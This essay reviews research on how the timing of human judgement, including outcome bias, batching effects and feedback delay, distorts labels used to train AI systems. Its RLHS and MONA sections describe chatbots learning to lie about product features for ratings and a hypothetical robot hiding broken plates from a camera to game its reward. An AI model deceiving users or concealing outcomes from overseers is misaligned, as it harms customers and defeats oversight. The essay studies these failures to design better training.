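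A supervisor marking a trainee is probably the closest human counterpart to labelling a system in training. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) had 62 supervisors read six cases and score a trainee doctor from 1 to 10. In one case, the trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The trainee makes this omission in both versions of the case, but the patient recovers on antibiotics in one and gets worse in the other because there was a clot.

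Supervisors gave an average score of 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The minimum pass in the Dutch system is 6, so luck moved the average score from a pass to a fail. Writing feedback and then scoring again made no significant difference. There was no version without an outcome, so the study can't show which outcome skewed the scores. The lower score may well have been fairer, because the trainee had made a real mistake. In that case, knowing about the good outcome made the judgement worse by hiding the mistake.

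The supervisors made more negative points when the patient came to harm (2.35 per case, compared with 1.80), even though about 97% of all their points concerned the trainee's reasoning rather than the result. If reviewers of machines behave similarly, a developer who reads their comments will see sensible criticisms of the decision and no obvious sign of outcome bias.

All the participants in these studies read short written cases, and none was training a machine. A reviewer may feel less sympathy or blame for a robot than for a colleague. But the bias appears among students, online workers and experienced doctors, so there is no strong reason to expect paid labellers to be free of it.

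### When the outcome is evidence

Ignoring the outcome is sometimes foolish. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four wars just like the one with the Gurkhas, who won two of them. If the Gurkhas win again, the judge has good reason to raise the estimate of their chances above 50%. A simple count of three wins in five gives 60%.

How much an outcome reveals depends on what the reviewer already knew. Suppose, as an invented example, that the robot's owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the shelf is too weak for heavy dishes. A weak shelf would collapse within the week 90% of the time and a sound one 1% of the time. After a collapse, the chance that the shelf was weak is:

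(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.91

Her belief has gone from 10% to 91%, so she should want the robot to avoid that shelf. The heart operation is different. The risk of death was known to be 8% and a single death doesn't change that risk, so for the purpose of judging the decision, the outcome is only luck.

It also matters what the label is for. A disciplinary panel decides whether a doctor acted reasonably on the information available, so it would be unfair to use facts that emerged later. A developer wants to know whether the robot should do the same thing again in a similar situation, regardless of whether it deserved blame. If the shelf turned out to be weak, the developer wants the policy to take account of that, as long as the robot's sensors can pick up some sign of weakness.

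If the robot can't tell weak shelves from sound ones, its policy has to treat them alike. The best it can do is act on the average result across shelves that look the same. A single collapse is only one of the results in that average, so the owner shouldn't treat it as proof that the robot chose badly.

### What a learner makes of contaminated labels

Outcome error was one of the terms in the sum that described a label. A simple model shows when it misleads a learner and when it only adds noise. Let w be the weight that a reviewer gives to the outcome, between 0 and 1:

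label = (1 − w) × decision quality + w × outcome

Suppose that the quality of a decision is the average outcome it would have if the system made it many times. Any single outcome then equals the quality plus luck, and luck averages out to zero. Substituting this into the formula gives:

label = decision quality + w × luck

The label equals the quality on average, whatever w is. Looking at outcomes therefore makes the labels noisier but not biased, and more labels will reduce the noise. If luck has a standard deviation of 30 points and w is 0.5, the outcome adds noise with a standard deviation of 15 points.

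Some attention to outcomes can even improve a label, because reviewers aren't perfect judges of quality. Say that a reviewer's own assessment has a random error with a standard deviation of 10, unrelated to luck. The weight that gives the smallest total error is:

w = (assessment error)² / ((assessment error)² + luck²)

When luck has a standard deviation of 30, the best weight for the outcome is 0.1, which reduces the label's typical error only from 10 to 9.5. Giving the outcome half the weight would raise the typical error to about 16. But if luck has a standard deviation of only 5, the best weight is 0.8, and the typical error falls to 4.5. So reviewers should give outcomes substantial weight when outcomes depend mainly on the decision, and very little otherwise.

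That reassuring result about bias holds only if reviewers weigh gains and losses evenly and see a fair sample of outcomes. For example, if action A always yields 6 and action B yields +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, B is the better choice because its average is 7.

With w at 0.5, a reviewer who sees B succeed gives it 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.5. A reviewer who sees it fail gives it 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−20) = −6.5. The average label is 0.9 × 8.5 + 0.1 × (−6.5) = 7, which is correct. Now suppose reviewers feel losses 2.5 times as strongly as gains. They react to the −20 as if it were −50, and the label after a failure drops to −21.5. B's average label is then 5.5, below A's 6, so the system learns to prefer the worse action.

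With this loss weighting, B's average label is 7 − 3w, so A has the higher average when w exceeds one third. If w is fixed at 0.5, this happens when reviewers weight losses more than twice as heavily as gains. The figure of 2.5 is only an illustration. The Dutch physicians reacted more strongly to the bad outcome in two of the cases in the table and to the good one in the third, so a developer can't assume that losses always have the larger effect.

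Selective review does the same kind of harm without any loss weighting. Plaum and colleagues note that hospitals are likely to investigate bad outcomes more often than good ones, even when the care was similar. Periodic reviews of machines could easily work in the same way, since a breakage is a natural reason to open the log. The average label then becomes:

average label = decision quality + w × (average outcome among reviewed cases − decision quality)

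B's average label falls to 5.8 if reviewers look at all of its failures but only half of its successes, and to 1 if they look at equal numbers of each.

| How reviewers judge B | B's average label | Action with the higher label |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the outcome | 7.0 | B |
| Give the outcome half the weight | 7.0 | B |
| Half the weight, with losses counted 2.5 times | 5.5 | A |
| Half the weight, with half the successes skipped | 5.8 | A |
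| Half the weight, with equal numbers of successes and failures | 1.0 | A |

The choice of which cases to review does harm only because the outcome influences the label. A reviewer who ignored the outcome completely would give B a 7 in every case, whichever cases came up for review.

These calculations assume that reviewers give scores. A comparison records which of two outputs is better, but not by how much. For example, an action C that yields +10 with probability 0.9 and −60 with probability 0.1 has an average of 3, far below A's 6. But C succeeds 90% of the time, and with w at 0.5, a reviewer who sees it succeed values it at 6.5 and prefers it to A.

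A reward model fitted to those comparisons would score C about 2.2 points above A, the difference at which the comparison formula gives C a 90% chance of being chosen. The occasional disaster counts as one lost comparison, just like a minor disappointment. So knowing the outcome can push scores towards excessive caution and comparisons towards gambles that usually succeed.

Even unbiased scores are unreliable when accidents are rare. Suppose the robot leaves a pan handle sticking out over the edge of the stove, and this causes an accident once in a thousand times. Among 200 labels on this behaviour, there is an 82% chance that none follows an accident. In that case, every label would be a little too high, because each reviewer has seen things turn out fine. The average is correct only over many thousands of labels, and few developers will collect that many on one behaviour.

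### When judges who don't know the outcome do worse

Outcome knowledge may need to be handled carefully or avoided, but a judge without it has to predict the outcome, and a system can learn to influence that prediction.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with chatbots that advise shoppers. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer can't. The customer asks questions, decides whether to buy, and rates the service. A rating given straight after the conversation, like a user's thumbs up, depends on what the customer expects from the purchase.

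The researchers distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. Both use the customer's *utility*, which is the sum of the benefits from what the customer does afterwards, with later benefits counting for less.

foresight value = expected utility, given what the customer believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected utility, given a prediction of the world that the conversation did not influence

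In the experiment, buying nothing had a utility of 0 and buying something unsuitable had a utility of −1. The utility of a suitable product was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable choice scored 1. Suppose a customer needs 8K, but none of the televisions has it. If the chatbot falsely claims that the cheapest set has 8K and the customer is 90% sure the claim is true, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The hindsight value is −1 because the set lacks 8K. An honest answer leads the customer to buy nothing, which scores 0 either way. A judge therefore rewards the lie when going by foresight and the honest answer when going by hindsight.

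This is worse than random noise, because the error depends on what the chatbot does. Training on such ratings will make the chatbot more persuasive, whether or not its claims are true. Liang and colleagues argue that knowing the outcome removes this incentive. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows the judge a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. The outcome comes from a *world model*, here a language model that predicts what would happen next. The prediction may be wrong, but exaggerating won't improve the chatbot's rating if the prediction doesn't depend on what the chatbot said.

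A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, produced the training labels instead of humans. It played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged which of two conversations had gone better. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. They trained some smaller models on ratings given right after the conversation and others on ratings given after the simulated outcome.

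With immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. In the shopping task, utility eventually became negative, meaning customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and utility rose.

The researchers then tested two finished models on 200 people recruited online. Each person shopped with one of the models, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

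| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. A developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that served customers much better. For the model trained on immediate ratings, a customer's first rating did not correlate significantly with the true utility of the purchase, but for the other model it did.

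The difference extended slightly beyond shopping, the only subject of the training conversations. On a set of tests for made-up content, where higher is better, the original model scored an average of 0.44. It scored 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

This doesn't contradict the research on outcome bias. The participants who judged the heart operation already had all the relevant facts, so the outcome could only mislead them, whereas the shoppers lacked the fact that mattered until the outcome supplied it. In the formula, the shoppers' case has little luck and a large error in the unaided assessment, so the best value of w was high. That error was also consistently in one direction, which strengthens the case for using the outcome.

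The benefit came from information rather than waiting. A judge who could read the product table during the conversation would have caught the false claim about 8K immediately. For some systems, it may be easier to give the live judge the facts than to wait for the consequences.

Hindsight ratings could also be unfair to an honest chatbot. In some of the conversations, the product table did not specify whether a product had a certain feature. If the chatbot says so, and the customer buys the product anyway and finds it lacks the feature, a judge may still mark the chatbot down. A simulation can reduce this problem by generating several possible outcomes for the same decision, which partly averages out luck, whereas a real customer experiences only one outcome.

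The human study tested the trained models but did not use the participants' ratings for training. It therefore supports the claim that the hindsight-trained chatbot was better, but provides less evidence about whether real people's hindsight ratings would have trained it equally well. Shopping for a single product is also a simple task. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not capture cause and effect in long, multi-stage processes.

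### Approval that doesn't wait for the outcome

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar and colleagues address long processes and recommend something close to the opposite. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It targets *reward hacking*, where a system gets a high reward in a way its designers did not intend, particularly hacks that take several steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to all the rewards that follow it:

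value of a step = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + ...

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Counting later rewards lets a system learn to prepare for the future, but also to prepare an exploit. Suppose an owner rewards her robot on Sunday if the video shows no broken dishes. On Monday, the robot pushes a cupboard into the camera's line of sight. On Wednesday, it breaks a plate and leaves the pieces behind the cupboard. On Sunday, the owner sees no broken dishes in the video and gives the robot the full reward.

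If the robot loses 1 point for the effort of pushing the cupboard on Monday and later gains 10 points as a result, the training algorithm credits Monday's step with about 9, and the robot will do it again. Training reinforces the plan whether or not anyone understands it. Better hindsight doesn't help here, because the robot has arranged the outcome that the owner sees.

Under *MONA*, later rewards don't flow back to earlier steps. The training algorithm looks only at a single step, for which it uses:

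value of a step = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The system can therefore still learn actions whose benefits come later, but only if a person, or a model standing in for one, predicts those benefits. Most owners would see no point in moving a cupboard in front of the camera, so Monday's step would get no approval and still lose the robot 1 point. Training would therefore not reinforce it.

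The protection depends on the owner judging the step without being influenced by how it turned out. If she waited until Sunday and approved of everything that had led to a clean-looking kitchen, her approval would reintroduce the reward for the exploit. She could still judge the step on Sunday instead of live, using a recording that stops on Monday, as long as nothing she has learned since affects her estimate.

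*MONA* does not prevent hacks that work within a single step. A robot that hides a broken plate in one movement, or a chatbot that tells one convincing lie, can still earn approval from an overseer who doesn't notice. *MONA* argues that these hacks are easier to deal with. The method also limits the system to strategies whose value the overseer can recognise. A robot that discovered an odd but excellent way of loading the dishwasher might never get approval for its puzzling first move.

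*MONA* relies on the overseer's foresight, while RLHS relies on outcomes. Liang and colleagues found that a chatbot can learn to manipulate the overseer's foresight, and a system that acts over many steps may be able to arrange or conceal outcomes. Simulated outcomes give a developer partial protection that real ones don't, because the chatbot can't tamper with a prediction that doesn't depend on its words.

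Whether knowing the outcome improves a judgement therefore depends largely on whether the system can more easily influence the judge's prediction or the outcome the judge later sees. A chatbot that recommends televisions can more easily influence the prediction, because the customer relies on it for the facts and it can't change the number of pixels on a screen the customer has already bought. Outcomes like this one, which arrive soon and depend little on chance, are a good basis for a label.

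A robot or software agent that works unsupervised for days can change its surroundings, and sometimes the evidence of its performance. If its overseers understand the task well enough to tell whether a step makes sense, rewarding the steps they approve of is safer than rewarding the result. Approval also suits decisions whose results depend mostly on luck, like the heart operation, because an expert who knows the odds learns almost nothing from one patient's outcome.

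Some systems can distort both what people expect from a decision and the results they later see. An agent that manages investments could mislead its client about a risky plan, and could also delay losses until after the yearly review. Neither the client's expectations nor the reported return would then be a safe basis for training. Whenever the developer collected the judgement, it would need facts that the agent doesn't control, such as an account balance obtained directly from the bank.

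## Does judging many decisions in one sitting change the labels?

Suppose the robot's owner judges the week's forty jobs from recordings that stop before the outcome, so she doesn't have to remember anything and doesn't know how the jobs turned out. She could watch all forty on Sunday, or six or seven a day, a few days behind the robot. The average delay is about the same either way, so any difference between the two sets of labels would come from batching.

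Batching could change her labels in four ways. The score she has just given may pull the next one towards it, so a mediocre job gains from following an excellent one. The excellent job may instead make the mediocre one look worse than it is. Her standard may also drift, becoming stricter or more lenient as the session goes on. She may also be tired by the thirtieth recording.

### The influence of the previous case

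Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for the first two effects in labels that online workers had given to several collections of text. They fitted a formula like this one:

label = b₀ + b₁ × previous label + b₂ × correct answer + random noise

If workers judged each item on its own merits, b₁ would be zero. A positive b₁ means that the next label shifts towards the previous one, and a negative b₁ means that it shifts away.

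In two tasks with only two possible answers, b₁ was negative. In the first, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, in runs of 20 items. In the second, they judged which of two events came first, in runs of 10. Among workers who agreed with experts at least 60% of the time, b₁ was −0.17 for the first task and −0.57 for the second, measured as changes in log odds. A worker with a 50% chance of answering "true" after a "false" would have a 46% chance of answering "true" after a "true" in the first task, and a 36% chance in the second.

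Workers may have been comparing each item with the one before, which psychologists call a *contrast effect*. Or they may have believed that a run of one answer made the other more likely to come next, which is the *gambler's fallacy*.

A third task is closer to labelling for machine learning, because workers scored the output of translation systems, rating 100 sentences in a row on a 100-point scale. b₁ was positive but small. Among good workers, a score one standard deviation above average raised the next score by 0.03 standard deviations. Among workers who had failed the quality checks, it raised the next score by 0.19 standard deviations.

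For the good workers, the pull was about three times as strong in the first third of the batch as in the last. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people need time to settle on how to use the scale. This favours longer sessions, because an owner who judges six recordings a day may never get past the stage where the pull is strongest.

An effect this small still matters if everyone sees the items in the same order, as these workers did. Translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because the same preceding translations had influenced all of them. Mathur and colleagues warn that such scores are a poor basis for training automatic metrics, models that predict how people would score a translation. Reward models do much the same for other kinds of output.

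It is hard to predict whether the previous case will pull the next label toward it or push it away, even from whether people use a scale or answer yes or no. The translation scores showed a pull, but *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), in which people also used a scale to score how subjective texts were, describes a push. One annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to score the next ones lower. When workers rated news headlines for anger, joy and other emotions, the good workers showed no significant effect in either direction. Giving six other ratings between one anger rating and the next may have weakened the influence, and the small dataset may have made any effect harder to detect.

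### Judges, loan officers and umpires

People who make decisions for a living are also less likely to say yes right after saying yes. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found this pattern among American asylum judges, Indian loan officers and baseball umpires, for whom a yes meant granting asylum, approving a loan or calling a strike.

| Decision | Change in the chance of a yes after a yes |
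|---|---|
| Asylum judges, all consecutive cases | −0.5 percentage points |
| Asylum judges, same type of case on the same day, without the most extreme judges | −3.3 points |
| Loan officers with no reward for spotting bad loans | −8.1 points |
| Loan officers with a reward for spotting bad loans | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Umpires, pitches near the edge of the strike zone | −3.5 points |
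| Umpires, obvious pitches | −0.2 points |

The umpires provide the clearest evidence of error, because cameras record where each pitch went and so show the correct call. In the loan officers' experiment, each session had four good loans and two bad ones in random order, so after a good file the next one really was less likely to be good (60%, compared with 80% after a bad one). But nobody told the officers this, and when the researchers took the quality of each loan into account, the effect only fell from 8.1 points to 7.1. If officers had worked out the pattern, those with the most to gain from accuracy would probably have used it most, yet they showed hardly any effect.

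The effect was stronger when consecutive cases were similar or close together in time, and the cases in a Sunday session of forty household jobs are both. It was weaker for experienced judges and for loan officers who spent longer on a file. It mattered most for decisions that could have gone either way, so, like outcome bias, it does the most harm to the labels on those decisions.

In the 2016 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues say the evidence fits the gambler's fallacy best, but they can't completely rule out contrast effects. A developer may not need to know which is responsible, since both bias the label in the same direction. The loan experiment suggests that paying reviewers partly for their accuracy on cases with known answers could reduce this bias.

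### Mammograms one after another

Radiology comes closer to a direct test of batching. In breast screening, a radiologist examines a woman's X-ray images, called mammograms, and decides whether to *recall* her for further tests. The images are a complete record, and nobody yet knows the outcome. In some clinics radiologists read mammograms in uninterrupted batches, while in others they read each one when it comes in or between other tasks.

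In *Batch Reading and Interrupted Interpretation of Digital Screening Mammograms*, radiologists recalled 9.98% of the 9,832 cases they read in batches, a significantly lower rate than for interrupted reading. Cancer detection did not differ significantly. AuntMinnie's *COVID-19 shows that offline mammography reading reduces recall rates* reports on 17 radiologists before and after they switched to batches in 2020. They judged 8.9% of mammograms abnormal when reading them live and 7.8% when reading them later in batches. They found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women live and 6.3 in batches, but these rates are based on only 51 and 47 cancers, too few to tell whether batching led them to miss any.

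Other comparisons found no difference. According to AuntMinnie's *Immediate mammo read offers little more than instant gratification*, radiologists at Duke University read 3,441 mammograms while the women waited and 3,932 in batches, with similar rates of recall and detection. *Impact of Immediate Interpretation of Screening Tomosynthesis Mammography on Performance Metrics* also found no significant difference for tomosynthesis, a newer scan that produces three-dimensional images.

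All of these studies compared existing records, so the women or the working conditions may also have differed. Still, batching either reduced false alarms or changed very little, which is some evidence that it didn't make radiologists careless.

### Does attention fade?

The worry about long sessions goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators began missing submarines after about 30 minutes on watch. Psychologists have since found a similar decline, called the *vigilance decrement*, in many laboratory tasks.

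Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, ran a very large trial to see whether judging many cases in one sitting affects breast screening. In England, two readers independently check each woman's mammograms, in batches with a median of 35 women. For half of the batches, chosen at random, the second reader went through the cases in the opposite order to the first. If attention fades during a batch, this should help the two readers find more cancers between them, because each woman would come early in at least one reader's batch or in the middle of both.

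Reviewing cases in opposite orders made almost no difference to how many cancers the two readers found. Among 1,194,147 women, they found cancer in 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. At some centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a benefit, but the result was the same at the 16 centres where this was not possible.

However, the researchers noticed, without having set out to test it, that a single reader's recall rate fell from 6.4% to 4.6% over the first 40 cases of a batch, while the reader's cancer detection rate stayed about the same.

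Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used data from the trial to follow readers through longer sessions. They counted cases since the reader's last break of at least 20 minutes, and included cancers that came to light up to three years later. The share of cancers that readers found did not change significantly over 200 cases, which took most of them more than two hours. Their recall rate kept falling:

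| Cases since the last break | Recall rate |
|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% |
| 40 | 3.99% |
| 100 | 3.69% |
| 200 | 3.24% |

When two readers went through the same cases in opposite orders, both recalled fewer women as they went along, so easier cases late in the batch can't explain the decline. It also appeared when the researchers compared sessions of similar length, so it wasn't caused by fast, relaxed readers choosing longer sessions.

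Norwegian data are less reassuring. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists:

| Position in the batch | Cancers found | False alarms per 100 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.4 |
| 60 | 87.7% | 4.9 |
| 150 | 85.9% | 4.3 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 3.3 |

Here the readers missed more cancers as the batch went on. The first column of percentages counts only cancers that at least one of the two radiologists noticed, so the true figures are lower. Backmann and colleagues left out the first three cases of each batch because staff had apparently sometimes moved suspicious cases to the front. If staff also moved some of these cases to positions just after the third, that could explain part of the trend.

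The two countries' results may have the same cause. If a reader recalls a woman whenever her image looks more suspicious than some threshold, then raising the threshold during the session will reduce false alarms. The reader will miss more cancers only if some of them fall between the old threshold and the new one. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers start with such a low threshold that they miss almost no additional cancers when it rises, while Norwegian readers can raise theirs less before they miss more cancers.

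If this explanation is right, the reader's standard changes more than their ability to tell healthy tissue from cancer. That is good news for patients in England, but for someone collecting labels it means the same image can get a different label depending on its position in the session. The recall rate was about 30% lower at the end of a long session than at the start. This drift happened to be useful because the readers started out too cautious. A reviewer of household robots could just as easily start with a sensible standard and drift away from it.

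Breaks partly reset a reader's standard. Readers who had been away for at least eight hours started at a recall rate of about 5%, while any break of 20 minutes or more brought the rate back to about 4.7%. If the owner judged six recordings a day, her standard would probably be close to its starting point every time. A starting point that was too harsh would do a reward model little harm, because it would be equally harsh for every job.

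### Tiredness and speed

The mammogram readers could look at each image for as long as they liked, while a radar operator gets only one chance to see a blip. A reviewer with a recording is more like the mammogram readers. But the readers in England examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and know that someone may die if they make a mistake. Paid labellers have less training and less reason to care, and may not stay as accurate for two hours.

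People can also feel tired without making noticeably more mistakes. In *Take a break* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2023), 45 breast screeners read 40 difficult cases, which took an average of 106 minutes. The 21 who took a break reported 33% fatigue afterwards, compared with 44% for the others. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the study had so few readers and cases that it could easily have missed a small difference.

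Batching also saves time. The English readers spent an average of 74 seconds on each case at the start of a session and 55 seconds by the 200th, by which point they were reading about a third more cases per hour. In *Chain Reactions*, Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) found that people doing online writing tasks also finished simple jobs faster straight after another job of the same type. The extra speed is worth having if the additional labels are about as good. In Norway, though, Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading accounted for about 17% of the fall in correctly flagged cancers.

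A hard case does not necessarily make the next judgement worse. In *Task Sequence Design*, Yin, Chen and Sun gave people sequences of three tasks and found that the quality of their work on a task was similar whether it followed an easier or a harder one.

### When the standard drifts

Drift does the most damage when reviewers watch recordings in chronological order. Suppose the developer updates the robot after twenty of the week's forty jobs, and it starts putting dishes on the high shelf instead of the low one. Both shelves are equally good, and every job deserves 60 out of 100. The owner watches the recordings in order from Monday and becomes slightly more lenient each time, scoring each job a quarter of a point higher than the one before.

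The first twenty jobs get an average score of 62.4 and the last twenty get 67.4. A reward model trained on these labels would score the high shelf 5 points above the low one for no good reason. The error can also hide real progress. If the new behaviour were 5 points better and the owner became stricter at the same rate, the two averages would be equal.

Statistical analysis of these scores alone can't show whether the robot changed or her judging did, because she judged the late jobs late in the session. Adding reviewers doesn't help either if they all watch from Monday onwards and their judgements drift in a similar way.

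If the owner shuffles the recordings, each version of the robot gets some early positions and some late ones. Her drift is still there, but it favours the high shelf in some shuffles and the low shelf in others. With one reviewer, the typical error in the difference between the two averages falls from 5 points to about 0.9. What happens with more reviewers depends on whether they share an order:

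| Order of the recordings | Typical error, one reviewer | Typical error, nine reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Random, but the same for everyone | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Random, different for each reviewer | 0.9 | 0.3 |

These figures include only the error from drift. In the last row, that error is ordinary noise that averages out across reviewers. In the second row, all reviewers share whatever unfairness the single shuffle produced. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend a separate random order for each worker, which also turns the influence of the previous case into noise.

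Giving each annotator a different order can make labels look less reliable than they are. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* suggests that its annotators' scores may have differed partly because each had their own random order. A developer who judges quality by agreement might therefore prefer to give everyone the same order, even though that is the worse method.

Shuffling also removes context. If the robot left a pan in the sink because the previous job had filled the dishwasher, a reviewer who sees the pan before seeing that job may mark the robot down unfairly. The owner can preserve some of the context by shuffling whole jobs instead of individual steps.

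### Comparing side by side

If the owner watches two recordings side by side and picks the better one, she judges both at the same point in the session, so her leniency at that moment can't favour either. Pairing recordings from before and after the update also lets her check whether the robot improved, which she can't do from a chronological list of scores.

Comparisons don't remove every order effect. After choosing the recording on the left four times in a row, a reviewer may feel that the right one is due, just as an umpire hesitates to call another strike. If software places the recordings on the left and right at random, this error favours neither version of the robot, but it still adds noise, mostly when the two recordings are similar in quality. None of the studies above had people choose between two answers from a language model, so they don't show how large the effect would be in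 the kind of labelling that language-model developers use most.

Drift can also affect what a reviewer looks for. If the owner cares mainly about speed early in the session and tidiness later, a fast but messy job may win an early comparison and lose a later one. Seeing both recordings at once doesn't prevent this, because her criteria have changed, not just her leniency.

### Showing the same case twice

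Repeating a few cases lets a developer measure drift instead of just spreading it around. The translation batches that Mathur and colleagues analysed were built with checks of this kind. Each had 70 ordinary machine translations and 30 control items:

- 10 exact repeats of translations elsewhere in the batch;
- 10 deliberately damaged copies, which should score lower than the originals;
- 10 translations by a human expert, which should score high.

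A careful worker gives similar scores to the repeats and clearly lower ones to the damaged copies. The scores of workers who failed these checks depended about six times as strongly on the previous label as the scores of workers who passed. Removing careless workers therefore also removes much of this order effect.

To measure drift, the owner could watch five recordings near the start of the session and the same five near the end. If the second scores are 10 points higher on average, she has probably become more lenient, and the developer can adjust the scores in between. But if her scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average change across five repeats has a typical error of about 6 points, so a 10-point drift would be hard to tell from chance. Over ten sessions with five repeats each, the error falls to about 2 points, which is small enough to detect that drift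 if she drifts in a similar way each time.

This works only if she judges each repeat afresh. If she recognises a recording and gives it the same score to be consistent, the developer will conclude that her standard is steady when it isn't. Routine jobs make better repeats than memorable ones, because she is much less likely to recognise a recording of plates going into a cupboard than one of a plate hitting the floor.

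## What goes wrong when people judge a system while it acts?

An owner who judges each of the robot's jobs as it happens doesn't have to rely on memory or work through forty recordings later, but her labels can be wrong for other reasons. She may react after the robot has moved on to something else, or take over too late to prevent a mistake. She may judge the robot against what she has come to expect of it, or approve an action without looking.

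### Reaction time

Live feedback always arrives a little late. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual delay as 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, a figure from Knox's doctoral thesis. This delay matters when a system acts quickly. The paper's robot chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, so it made between 6 and 24 further decisions before the trainer's response to the first one arrived. The training program has to work out which decision the trainer was responding to.

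TAMER, the method behind the Tetris experiment, divides each signal among recent steps. Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, restate the rule. The developer first chooses a probability distribution for the delay. The credit for a past step is then the probability that the delay fell within that step's interval:

credit = P(signal time − step's end < delay < signal time − step's start)

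Suppose the robot lifts a plate, swings it towards the cupboard and lets go, and each step takes 0.3 seconds. The owner presses "bad" at 0.9 seconds, just as the last step ends. The developer has assumed that the owner's delay is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, and never outside that range.

| Step | Time of the step | Delay, if she meant this step | Part of that range the developer allows | Credit |
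|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0 to 0.3 s | 0.6 to 0.9 s | 0.6 to 0.8 s | 1/3 |
| Swing | 0.3 to 0.6 s | 0.3 to 0.6 s | 0.3 to 0.6 s | 1/2 |
| Let go | 0.6 to 0.9 s | 0 to 0.3 s | 0.2 to 0.3 s | 1/6 |

A press worth −1 becomes labels of −0.33, −0.5 and −0.17. If she presses twice, the program adds the credits from both presses. If she was objecting to the way the robot let go, five sixths of the blame goes to the wrong steps. One press isn't enough to identify the step she disliked. Over many jobs, though, the blame should build up on the step that keeps preceding her complaints, as long as the robot also lifts and swings plates in jobs she likes.

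Deep TAMER uses the same kind of probability to weight its training data, but allows delays of up to 4 seconds. In the plate example, the three steps together would get only 18% of the weight, and the rest would go to whatever the robot did in the three seconds before it picked up the plate. Yet Warnell and colleagues report that 15 minutes of such feedback produced a program that played Bowling better than humans. Training can evidently succeed with imprecise credit when the task repeats and the trainer gives plenty of signals.

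MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), shifts every signal back by a fixed number of steps. On their robot this was six, or about 0.2 seconds. Earlier steps also get some credit, which halves about every half second further back. For a special +4 reward, the credit halves only about every four minutes, so a trainer can approve a long sequence of actions at once.

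*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when a developer ignores the delay. A simulated observer approved each step that brought a program closer to the exit of a maze and disapproved of every other step. In the delayed condition, 30% of the signals arrived on time, 60% came one step late and 10% two steps late, so a training program that treats every signal as immediate attaches 70% of them to the wrong step. If the program steps towards the exit and then back, approval that arrives one step late is attached to the step back.

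Adding this feedback to the game's own rewards led to better learning than the rewards alone, but the advantage disappeared when the feedback was delayed. Arakawa and colleagues write that ignoring the delay can make human feedback "totally 'negative'", but in their reported results the feedback was useless rather than harmful. Their method spreads each signal over recent steps and learns from the game's rewards separately. It performed better even though it assumed the wrong delay distribution, which is encouraging because developers seldom know a trainer's true one.

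The more recent *GUIDE* (2024) has trainers hover a mouse over a scale to give a continuous score, and assumes that everyone responds with the same constant delay. That makes the credit calculation unnecessary, but real delays probably vary with how closely the trainer is concentrating and how complicated the scene is.

Credit assignment is much easier in periodic review, because a reviewer can pause the recording when the plate hits the cupboard and mark that moment. This matters mostly for systems that act quickly. A chatbot waits for its user after each reply, and the thumbs-down button under a reply shows which one the user is judging.

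### Taking over too late

Supervisors can be late by much more than their reaction time because they are distracted or are waiting to see whether the system will recover without help. This delay is particularly harmful for corrections, in which the supervisor takes control and the system is trained to imitate what she does. If she takes over when a plate is already slipping, her correction shows how to catch a slipping plate, but not how to hold one so that it doesn't slip.

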